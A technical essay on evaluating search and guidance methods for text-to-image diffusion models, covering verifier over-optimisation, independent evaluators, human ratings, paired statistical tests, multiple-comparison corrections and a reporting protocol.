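Guimarães and Perona's best-of-4 scores show the same effect. ImageReward rose by 155% on SDXL and 28% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it rose from −0.159 to 0.655, a gain that can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage because the starting score is negative. Dividing a gain by the standard deviation between seeds avoids this problem.

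Raw scores give a better idea of how much over-optimisation there was. When Rawal and colleagues selected images with HPSv3 or VQAScore, the ImageReward score reached only about 0.65 or 0.59, a gain of roughly 0.3, compared with 0.89 when they selected with ImageReward itself. The difference of about 0.6 is a rough upper estimate of ImageReward's error, because it also includes real qualities that the other two verifiers overlook. At least some of it is plainly error. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", selecting with ImageReward produced an image with a banana in it, and that image had the highest ImageReward score of all the verifiers' picks.

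Rawal and colleagues also point out that ImageReward reached 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds. They suspect the score favours a narrow kind of image and then stops distinguishing between candidates. Diminishing returns could explain much of this plateau. With Infinity-2B, Riise and colleagues raised ImageReward from 0.94 to 1.41 by choosing among 54 images, but only to 1.52 by choosing among 390.

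The consistent gains of the general verifiers are some evidence that they exploit no single metric, but the gains are small. If the range of 6 to 14% includes ImageReward, these verifiers raised it by less than 0.05, far less than HPSv3 or VQAScore did. A verifier that selects weakly will also look free of over-optimisation, so in a grid like this the size of the gains outside the matched pairs matters as well as their evenness.

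Ma and colleagues published a similar grid of absolute scores, using 96 FLUX.1-dev images for each DrawBench prompt. The ensemble in the last row ranks the images by each of the other three verifiers and picks the image with the best average rank. No search used Gemini, whose scores are in the last column.

| Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
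| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each of the three scores was highest when it guided the search. Selecting for aesthetics lowered CLIPScore and selecting for CLIPScore lowered aesthetics, because the aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input and CLIPScore depends little on how good the image looks. The ensemble was not the best on any of the three scores, but it got the highest grade from Gemini. To be selected by the ensemble, an image has to score well on all three models, and an error that only one of them makes counts for less.

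The damage in this grid is mild, since even the aesthetic search raised the grade Gemini gave. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their search only choosing among images the generator would produce anyway.

Ensembles are not always better. Ma and colleagues got higher scores with ImageReward alone than with an ensemble in all six categories of T2I-CompBench: colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and complex scenes. The aesthetic predictor lowered the ensemble's scores because it is little use for checking whether an image follows its prompt.

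### Where ImageReward, GenEval and people disagree

A verifier's score can also reverse the ranking of two alignment methods. Guimarães and Perona gave all their methods ImageReward as the verifier and then evaluated the images in four ways. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a compute multiplier of 4, where the last column is the share of images that human raters found to match the prompt:

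| Sampler | ImageReward | HPSv2 | GenEval | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | −0.159 | 0.257 | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.273 | 0.542 | 0.594 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 0.640 | 0.261 | 0.531 | 0.569 |
| DSearch | 0.783 | 0.275 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| PSP | 0.827 | 0.278 | 0.574 | 0.624 |

DSearch beat best-of-4 on ImageReward, 0.783 to 0.655, but lost by 3.6 points on GenEval and by 8 points with the raters. Reporting only ImageReward would have made DSearch look like a clear improvement. Five of the seven alternatives to best-of-4 in this study beat it on ImageReward, on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but only two (PSP and breadth-first search) also beat it on GenEval.

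The reversal also appeared when Guimarães and Perona used HPSv2 as the verifier instead of ImageReward. DSearch got the highest HPSv2 score on both older models and the lowest GenEval score of the four search methods they tested. They think methods that intervene during sampling are more prone to reward hacking than PSP, which only selects among starting noises.

DSearch also used a noisier sampler than best-of-4, and that alone could have lowered its GenEval score. But Feynman-Kac steering and breadth-first search used the same noisy sampler on these models and scored 0.531 and 0.564, so the sampler is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

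The ImageReward-guided search did not use HPSv2, but HPSv2 also ranked DSearch slightly above best-of-4. On SDXL the gap was wider, 0.301 to 0.290, while the raters again preferred best-of-4, by 68.2% to 64.9%. HPSv2 may share some of ImageReward's errors, since both learned from human preferences between images. Or DSearch may have made better-looking pictures that followed the prompt less closely, which would raise the HPSv2 score but not the other two measures. An evaluator therefore has to be independent of the verifier and measure the quality that the paper makes a claim about.

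### What raters and automatic checks miss

For the human ratings, Guimarães and Perona recruited 249 people with experience of evaluating AI output through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They rated 8,295 images, one for each combination of 553 GenEval prompts, five methods and three generators. Each rater saw about 100 images with their prompts and judged, yes or no, whether each image aligned with its prompt and whether it was of good quality. The answer buttons appeared after a short delay to discourage rushing. Three people rated each image, and the majority answer counted.

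The results included only the answers on alignment. The second question let raters record flaws such as a malformed hand or a blurry background separately, so that these would not affect their judgement of alignment. As a check, the researchers compared their ratings of ordinary samples with those from an earlier study that used the same instructions. The earlier study's raters accepted 56.6% of SDXL images and 77.0% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, both within four percentage points of the new figures.

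All three raters agreed on 80.3% of the images. The study used one seed per prompt, whereas the automatic scores are averages of three runs. PSP's lead over Feynman-Kac steering on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (84.1% to 83.7%) is a difference of two images, while DSearch's deficit on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 44 images.

Raters and GenEval did not always agree either. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, DSearch scored slightly below a single ordinary image on GenEval, but raters scored it higher, at 82.4% against 78.7%. Such disagreements can arise when GenEval's detector misses an object that people recognise, or when people miscount the objects in a crowded picture.

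Human ratings are also limited by the question raters are asked. If raters only say whether an image matches its prompt, their answers don't show which of two correct images a user would prefer. Guimarães and Perona left out four of the methods because of the time rating took. It took about 100 hours in total, and rating ten seeds would take about 1,000 hours. A sensible compromise is to run automatic metrics on many seeds and have people check the comparisons that the paper's main claim depends on.

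Neither approach can detect a loss of variety if it evaluates images one at a time. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues selected the images that a classifier most confidently recognised as the requested class. The Inception Score improved, but the images became more alike as the search grew, which eventually worsened the FID of the whole set. This matters to someone who wants several different suggestions, though perhaps not to someone who needs only one picture.

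### Curves over guidance strength

Gradient guidance is especially exposed to this problem because it can produce images the generator would never produce on its own. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) surveys the evaluations in 17 papers on guidance methods from 2022 to 2025. Fifteen of them reported no metric that could detect images that score well under the guiding model but no longer look like real examples. The other two reported precision and recall, which measure how realistic the generated images are and how much of the variety in real images they cover.

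At least four of the papers had a high risk of circular evaluation. One of them, FreeDoM, used the same networks to guide the images and to evaluate them. Lee and Lee also put Feynman-Kac steering in the high-risk group. That seems harsh, because Singhal and colleagues reported GenEval scores as well as ImageReward scores.

According to the survey's main table, only four papers varied the guidance strength systematically (the text elsewhere gives three). Lee and Lee name three methods, LGD, TFG and DAS, whose papers don't acknowledge that the method multiplies the number of evaluations, in TFG's case by up to 16. Some of these ratings involve judgement, and Lee and Lee were also arguing for their own metric.

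Their remedy has three parts, which they tested on 143 bird species. One classifier guides the image towards a species, and a different classifier checks whether the image shows that species. Because the two classifiers may share blind spots, another measure, Child FID, compares the guided images with real bird photographs. Finally, they run each generator at many guidance strengths and plot the results as a curve. The table shows some of the points for three generators. DiT predicts noise, JiT-H predicts the clean image and PixelFlow predicts velocity.

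| Generator | Guidance strength | Correct species | Child FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0 | 14.1% | 42.8 |
| DiT | 0.1 | 26.7% | 38.1 |
| DiT | 0.5 | 29.6% | 36.7 |
| JiT-H | 0 | 14.0% | 41.0 |
| JiT-H | 3 | 26.6% | 32.9 |
| JiT-H | 8 | 26.0% | 30.6 |
| PixelFlow | 0 | 13.6% | 44.1 |
| PixelFlow | 2 | 20.1% | 36.2 |
| PixelFlow | 5 | 18.1% | 47.7 |

DiT reaches the highest accuracy, but at equal accuracy, about 26.6%, JiT-H's images are clearly closer to real photographs. With strong guidance, DiT's bird images tended to repeat the same poses and dark backgrounds. As guidance gets stronger, PixelFlow improves up to a point and then gets worse on both measures, which a test at a single strength would miss. Guidance strength values also aren't comparable across generators, so comparing generators at equal strength would not be fair.

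Lee and Lee pool all species before computing Child FID, so a realistic picture of the wrong bird barely worsens the score. Child FID therefore needs to be used alongside the second classifier.

A style-transfer test with DiT shows that guidance can improve a score while making the images less useful. One version of CLIP guided DiT towards the style of a painting, and another measured the style match. At the highest guidance strength, DiT achieved its best style match, but the share of images in which a separate classifier recognised the subject fell from 89% to 1.5%. The second version of CLIP could not detect this because it measured only style.

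Search methods have settings that play the same role as guidance strength, such as the number of candidates or the $\lambda$ of Feynman-Kac steering. An experimenter can raise one of these settings in stages and plot the evaluator's score against the verifier's. If the curve flattens or turns down, further gains on the verifier are mostly error. When Guimarães and Perona plotted GenEval against ImageReward, the curve flattened at high ImageReward scores. This fits their result on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where PSP beat best-of-4 on ImageReward, 1.380 to 1.336, and tied with it on GenEval.

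### The same verifier for every method

A comparison scored by a separate evaluator is still unfair if the methods used different verifiers, because a better verifier improves any search. On SDXL, best-of-4 scored 0.629 on GenEval when Guimarães and Perona selected images with ImageReward and 0.617 when they used HPSv2. PSP with HPSv2 scored 0.625. Researchers who ran PSP with HPSv2 and compared it with another paper's best-of-4 result, obtained with ImageReward, would have concluded that PSP was slightly worse, even though PSP scores higher when both methods use the same verifier, whether ImageReward or HPSv2.

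A published comparison has this weakness. Riise and colleagues report that Infinity-2B with beam search beat FLUX.1-dev with random search in all six T2I-CompBench categories. They selected Infinity's images with LLaVA-OneVision and took the FLUX scores from Ma and colleagues' ensemble, although Ma and colleagues had also published better results with ImageReward. Since Riise and colleagues tested ImageReward too, the two generators can be compared with the same verifier:

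| Category | FLUX, ensemble | Infinity, LLaVA-OneVision | FLUX, ImageReward | Infinity, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Texture | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Position | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Number | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Complex scenes | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

When both models use ImageReward, FLUX leads on position and number, Infinity leads on colour, texture and complex scenes, and the two tie on shape. Infinity's advantage on position came from using LLaVA-OneVision. Using ImageReward to choose among 195 random Infinity images raised the position score only from 0.26 to 0.27.

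Using the same verifier also means using the same version and, if the verifier is a language model, the same instructions and answer scale. When a paper introduces both a new verifier and a new search method, it should also run best-of-N with the new verifier. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the verifier or the search method produced the gain.

### When the verifier's score is the goal

Sometimes the verifier measures exactly what the user wants. A designer might need an image that passes a particular automatic check, or an engineer might want to know how high a given score can go. The error term is then zero by definition, and the highest score at a stated budget is a legitimate result. Ma and colleagues call this case an oracle verifier. To show that search can work at all, they selected ImageNet images with the same metrics they reported. They describe this as a proof of concept,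 because users rarely know how someone will judge their images.

The verifier's score can also help diagnose why a method fails. If a search beats best-of-N on ImageReward but not on GenEval, the search works and the verifier is the weak part, so a better verifier might make the method a real improvement. If the search does not beat best-of-N even on ImageReward, a better verifier is less likely to help. Papers should therefore report the verifier's score beside the independent ones and label it as the score the method optimised.

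Rollover budget forcing had a large lead on counting prompts, but the same detector guided the search and scored the results. The lead therefore supports only the claim that the detector finds the requested number of objects more often in this method's images. To show that a prompt for six keys produces six keys, someone has to count them or use a detector that makes different mistakes.

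## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Two methods' average scores will differ somewhat by chance even when their budgets, prompts and starting noises match. To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, an experimenter needs its standard error, which depends on the number of independent observations.

### The prompt as the unit

Several images of one prompt are not independent observations. If a method is bad at drawing exactly six keys, all three of its images for that prompt will probably fail. The basic datum is therefore one number per prompt. For prompt $i$, average method A's evaluator score over its seeds, do the same for method B, and subtract to get $d_i$. The measured gap is the average of these differences over all $P$ prompts, and its standard error is

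$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt P},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for comparing language models on the same questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes software that reports it next to the unpaired version, and warns that leaderboards of bare averages treat every gap as meaningful.

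Treating grouped observations as independent can badly understate the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping.

Human votes have the same problem. Kim and Kim had 20 people compare their guidance method with ordinary guidance on 50 prompts, and 595 of the 1,000 votes for visual quality went to the new method. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval for its share would be 56% to 63%. But all 20 people judged the same pair of images for each prompt. If two votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is $1+19\times0.2=4.8$ times as large and the interval widens to 53% to 66%. It could widen further if each voter's tastes are consistent across prompts.

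### More prompts or more seeds

As in the earlier pairing example, the $d_i$ vary with the prompt (variance $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$) and with the luck of the noise (variance $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ for a single seed). With $S$ seeds per prompt, the average difference has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{P\,S}.$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding seeds shrinks only the second. The table uses the values from that example, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}=0.15$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=0.128$. The last column applies to claims about only the tested prompts, for which the first term drops out.

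| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Images returned per method | Standard error, similar prompts | Standard error, these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 553 | 1 | 553 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 553 | 3 | 1,659 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 1,659 | 1 | 1,659 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 553 | 10 | 5,530 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 5,530 | 1 | 5,530 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If good prompts are plentiful, adding new prompts is better than repeating old ones with new seeds. With a fixed set such as GenEval, the only option is to run more seeds per prompt.

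*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that limiting a claim to the questions tested makes sense only when those particular questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. Readers of an image benchmark usually want to know whether the difference would hold on similar prompts.

Extra seeds help little once $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}/S$ is well below $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$. In the example, the two are equal at about six seeds. Wang measured both variances on many language-model benchmarks and found that randomness in the answers usually added more variance to paired differences than the choice of questions did. The same is probably true of two alignment methods on one generator, since they tend to score well on the same prompts, but Wang's data don't cover images.

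An experimenter with at least two seeds per prompt can estimate both variance components. The variance of the difference across seeds, averaged over prompts, estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$. Dividing this estimate by $S$ and subtracting the result from $s_d^2$ gives an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$.

Many papers instead report the standard deviation of a few run averages, which is a poor estimate even of the variation caused by seeds. Wang simulated 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success and answered five times. The variance estimated from the five run averages was typically off by about 70%, while the estimate from the individual answers was off by about 3%. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half the measured value to six times it.

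FID has no per-prompt score, so the unit of analysis has to be the run. A single seed could reverse Kim and Kim's FID lead of 0.63, but averaging ten seeds brings its standard error down to about 0.24. The lead is then 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that it is real. Dufour and colleagues' rule of thumb for such cases is that $N$ runs can resolve a gap of about $2\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs.

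### A gap of one point on GenEval

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Guimarães and Perona report GenEval scores of 0.574 for PSP and 0.564 for breadth-first search. Both are averages of three runs on 553 prompts, without error bars. At a success rate of about 57%, the score of one run has a standard deviation of at most 0.021. If the methods' runs are independent, the gap between two three-run averages has a standard error of at most

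$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.57\times0.43}{3\times553}}\approx0.017 .$$

The gap of 0.010 is smaller than this. If we take the limit at face value, the 95% interval runs from −0.024 to 0.044, so we cannot tell from the published averages which method is better.

This calculation assumes one returned image per prompt and run, with separate noise for each. It applies only to these 553 prompts, and a claim about other, similar prompts would need a wider interval. The formula treats the score as a plain average over prompts, whereas GenEval averages six task scores. This makes little difference because each task has at least 80 prompts, and even if all six had exactly 80, the limit would rise only to 0.018.

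The true standard error is probably smaller than the limit, since prompts differ in difficulty. If the standard deviation per run is 0.016, as estimated from SDXL's task scores, the standard error would be 0.013, still larger than the gap of 0.010. Shared noise could reduce the error further, but the two methods' scores would need a correlation of about 0.85 for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. A correlation that high is unlikely, because PSP used a deterministic sampler and breadth-first search used a noisy one.

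Results on the other two generators do not establish the order either. PSP led by 0.009 on SDXL and tied on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its average lead across the three generators is 0.006, with a standard error of up to 0.009.

PSP's lead over best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more convincing. It is 0.032, almost twice the limit of 0.017. Both methods took their starting noises from the same bank, and a paired analysis might well confirm the lead.

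With a file listing how many of each method's three images passed for each prompt, a reader could calculate the actual standard error from the spread of the per-prompt differences, instead of only a limit on it. This standard error would already account for the correlation between the methods. The reader could also weight the six tasks correctly and check whether the lead comes from only one of them.

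Miller gives a formula for how many prompts an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, it needs

$$P=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}/S}{\delta^2}.$$

With the variances from the table above, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 11,800 prompts with one seed each or 5,100 with three. Detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 1,300 prompts with one seed each or 570 with three. GenEval with three seeds is therefore about the right size for detecting gains of 0.03, but far too small for gains of 0.01.

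### Intervals and tests from per-prompt scores

Suppose two methods have these differences in VQAScore on eight prompts, listed from the smallest to the largest in absolute size:

| Difference, A − B | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The average difference is 0.048. The paired bootstrap estimates its uncertainty by resampling the prompts. A program draws eight times at random from the eight differences, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and records the average of the draws. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval, which here is roughly 0.01 to 0.08. The standard formula, with the larger multiplier needed for such a small sample, gives 0.001 to 0.094. The bootstrap interval is too narrow with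 only eight prompts, but the two methods agree closely with several hundred.

When a prompt has several seeds, the program must resample them together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, also resamples whole groups. On GenEval, the program should also resample within each task and then average the six task scores.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the standard formula works as well. The bootstrap is more useful for other results, such as the time a method needs to reach a given score. For these, the program recomputes the whole curve from each resampled set of prompts.

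The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ranks in the table, and those of the negative differences add up to $1+3=4$. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, which gives $2^8=256$ equally likely patterns of signs. In seven of these patterns, the ranks of the negative differences add up to 4 or less, so the one-sided p-value is $7/256=0.027$. The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally extreme results in favour of B, is 0.055. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level only in the one-sided test. The two-sided test is the safer choice, since a new method can also be worse than the baseline.

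The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a few extreme prompts cannot dominate the result, but the result can also disagree with the average. Suppose a method gains 0.02 on 240 of 300 prompts and loses 0.10 on the other 60. Its average falls by 0.004, yet the Wilcoxon statistic is more than four standard deviations in its favour. A paper that reports the test should also report the interval for the average.

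Rawal and colleagues used one-sided Wilcoxon tests to compare Flash-BoN with best-of-N on GenAI-Bench. The first two columns of scores are areas under the score-time curve, and the others are scores after 90 seconds.

| Generator | Best-of-N, area | Flash-BoN, area | Best-of-N, 90 s | Flash-BoN, 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 1.3B | 0.645 | 0.666 (p < 0.05) | 0.709 | 0.731 (p < 0.05) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.594 | 0.680 (p < 0.05) | 0.727 | 0.754 (p < 0.01) |

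The significance levels are hard to reconcile with the sizes of the leads. On FLUX.1-dev, the evidence is weaker for the 0.086 lead in area than for the 0.027 lead at 90 seconds. If the test treated each of the 300 prompts as one unit, a lead of 0.086 would normally miss the 1% level only if the per-prompt differences had a standard deviation of at least about 0.64, which is implausibly large for scores between 0 and 1. The test may have used a different unit, and papers should state which one they used.

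McNemar's test is for scores that are either pass or fail. It uses only the prompts on which the two methods disagree, because the others do not favour either. Take one run on GenEval's 553 prompts with these invented counts:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 252 | 66 |
| A fails | 60 | 175 |

Method A passes 318 prompts and B passes 312, a gap of about one point, as between PSP and breadth-first search. With $b=66$ and $c=60$, the test statistic is

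$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{36}{126}=0.29,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.59. The paired standard error of the gap is 0.020. This is realistic, because Wang found that it is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/P}$ on language-model benchmarks, or 0.021 here.

A lead of six prompts could be significant only if the methods almost always agreed on which prompts passed. The exact p-value would be 0.03 if A alone passed six prompts and B alone passed none, but 0.07 if A alone passed seven and B alone passed one.

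With one seed, the Wilcoxon test is equivalent to McNemar's because all the non-zero differences have the same size. With three seeds, it is better to average each prompt's results over the seeds and then use the bootstrap or the Wilcoxon test. Entering all 1,659 pairs into McNemar's test would wrongly treat them as coming from separate prompts.

### Many methods at once

Each additional comparison is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. Guimarães and Perona's main results include eight alignment methods on three generators, which makes 28 pairs per generator and 84 in all. If all eight methods were equally good, about four of these pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

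Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false finding. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with $0.05/m$, $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant, by finding the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$ and accepting the first $k$. With four tests, they work as follows:

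| p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | yes | 0.025 | yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | no | 0.0375 | yes |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | no | 0.05 | no |

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they leave out of the paper. *evalci* enforces this by testing all pairs before it returns any result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also discusses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all the methods together. With two methods, it gives the same answer as a paired t-test. With more than two, a significant result means only that some methods differ, so the researcher still has to compare pairs to find out which.

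The simplest way to avoid a large correction for multiple comparisons is to name one main comparison in advance, usually the new method against best-of-N at equal running time. That comparison needs no correction, and the paper can present the rest as exploratory.

### Real but too small to matter

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. With 100,000 prompts and the variances used above, the standard error would be 0.0012, so a lead of 0.003 would be clearly significant even though no user would notice it. It is also a mistake to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two methods are equal. The interval of −0.024 to 0.044 for PSP and breadth-first search is compatible with a tie, but also with a lead of 0.04.

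It helps to decide beforehand how large a gain would matter. If the whole interval lies above that threshold, the gain is useful. If the whole interval lies between the threshold and its negative, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. An interval that crosses either of these limits leaves it unclear whether the difference is large enough to matter, even if the interval excludes zero.

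One way to choose the threshold is to convert the gain into compute. On SDXL, best-of-4 scored 0.100 above a single image. If gains grow in proportion to $e_N$, another 0.010 would take about 4.8 images instead of 4, or 20% more compute. A method that gains 0.010 over best-of-4 but takes 20% longer to run is then no better than best-of-N with the same extra compute.

A small gain in score can also mean a large saving in time when the baseline's curve is nearly flat. On the small Wan2.1 model, Flash-BoN led best-of-N by only 0.021 in area under the curve, but it matched best-of-N's 300-second score in about 90 seconds. On FLUX.1-dev, where the lead in area was four times as large, it needed about 160 seconds to do the same.

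### A protocol

The controls from the earlier sections fit together in this order:

1. Fix the generator's checkpoint, image size, number of steps and guidance strength. Give every method the same version of the same verifier. If a method needs a noisy sampler, also run single images and best-of-N with that sampler.
2. Split the prompts into a tuning set and a test set. Try equally many settings for the new method and for best-of-N on the tuning set. Before using the test set, write down the main comparison, the budget, the evaluator and the smallest gain that would matter.
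3. Compute a separate seed for each prompt, run and starting noise, and give every method the same ordered list of noises.
4. Log the forward and backward passes, decodings, verifier calls, seconds and peak memory for every prompt.
5. Run each method to the largest budget and read off the results for smaller budgets where the method allows it.
6. Report the average difference with a paired 95% interval on an evaluator that did not guide the search. Include the numbers of prompts and seeds and the correlation between the two methods' scores.
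7. Release a file with one row per prompt, method, run and budget, containing the seed, the verifier's score, the evaluator's score and the logged costs.

Step 5 works for best-of-N because the first 100 seconds of a 300-second run are the same as a 100-second run. It does not work for methods that set their early steps according to the total budget. PSP, for example, starts with more candidates when it has more compute, so stopping a 300-second run after 100 seconds is not equivalent to a 100-second run.

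Saved scores, like those from Guimarães and Perona's bank of 32 noises, avoid this for PSP because they give its result at every budget. Generating and scoring the bank for GenEval on Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 216 hours on an H200 GPU, or 44 seconds per image, compared with 9 seconds per image in their timed best-of-4 runs. The extra time probably comes from scoring every denoising step with two verifiers, so saving scores only at the steps where a schedule might prune would be much faster.

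Step 7 adds almost no work and lets other people check results that the original researchers did not. Wang could analyse more than 100,000 pairs of language models largely because benchmark maintainers had released results for individual questions.

### What it costs and what to cut

At 300 seconds per prompt, running one method once on 300 prompts takes 90,000 seconds, or 25 GPU-hours. Running five methods with three seeds each takes 375 GPU-hours, or 750 if the verifier has its own GPU, as in Rawal and colleagues' experiments. These totals are for one generator and exclude tuning.

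For pass-or-fail scores with the variances used above, the standard error would be 0.015, so the experiment could reliably detect a gain of about four points. A pilot on 30 tuning prompts with two seeds, which takes 5 GPU-hours per method, would show whether these variances are realistic. Putting the pilot's variances into the sample-size formula then gives the number of prompts the main run needs.

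If that takes too much compute, the first methods to drop are rivals that the main claim does not depend on. Keeping only the new method, best-of-N and the strongest rival reduces the compute from 375 GPU-hours to 225 and the number of tests, without making the remaining comparisons less precise.

Repeated seeds are the next thing to cut. Going from three seeds to one saves two thirds of the remaining time, leaving 75 GPU-hours, and raises the standard error from 0.015 to 0.022. Keeping three seeds but only 100 prompts would save as much time but raise the standard error to 0.026. A second seed on 50 of the prompts takes about 4 GPU-hours per method and still allows a rough estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$.

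Shortening the time limit should come after that, because it narrows the claim. A run of 100 seconds per prompt takes a third as long as one of 300 seconds, but it doesn't show which method is better at the longer limit. Reducing the number of prompts should come last.

Some parts of the protocol are not worth cutting. Shared noises and separate tuning prompts require no extra computation. The separate evaluator scores only the returned images. For three methods with one seed, that is 900 images, which take less than eight minutes at half a second each. Best-of-N at equal running time takes 25 GPU-hours per run, but the main comparison depends on it.
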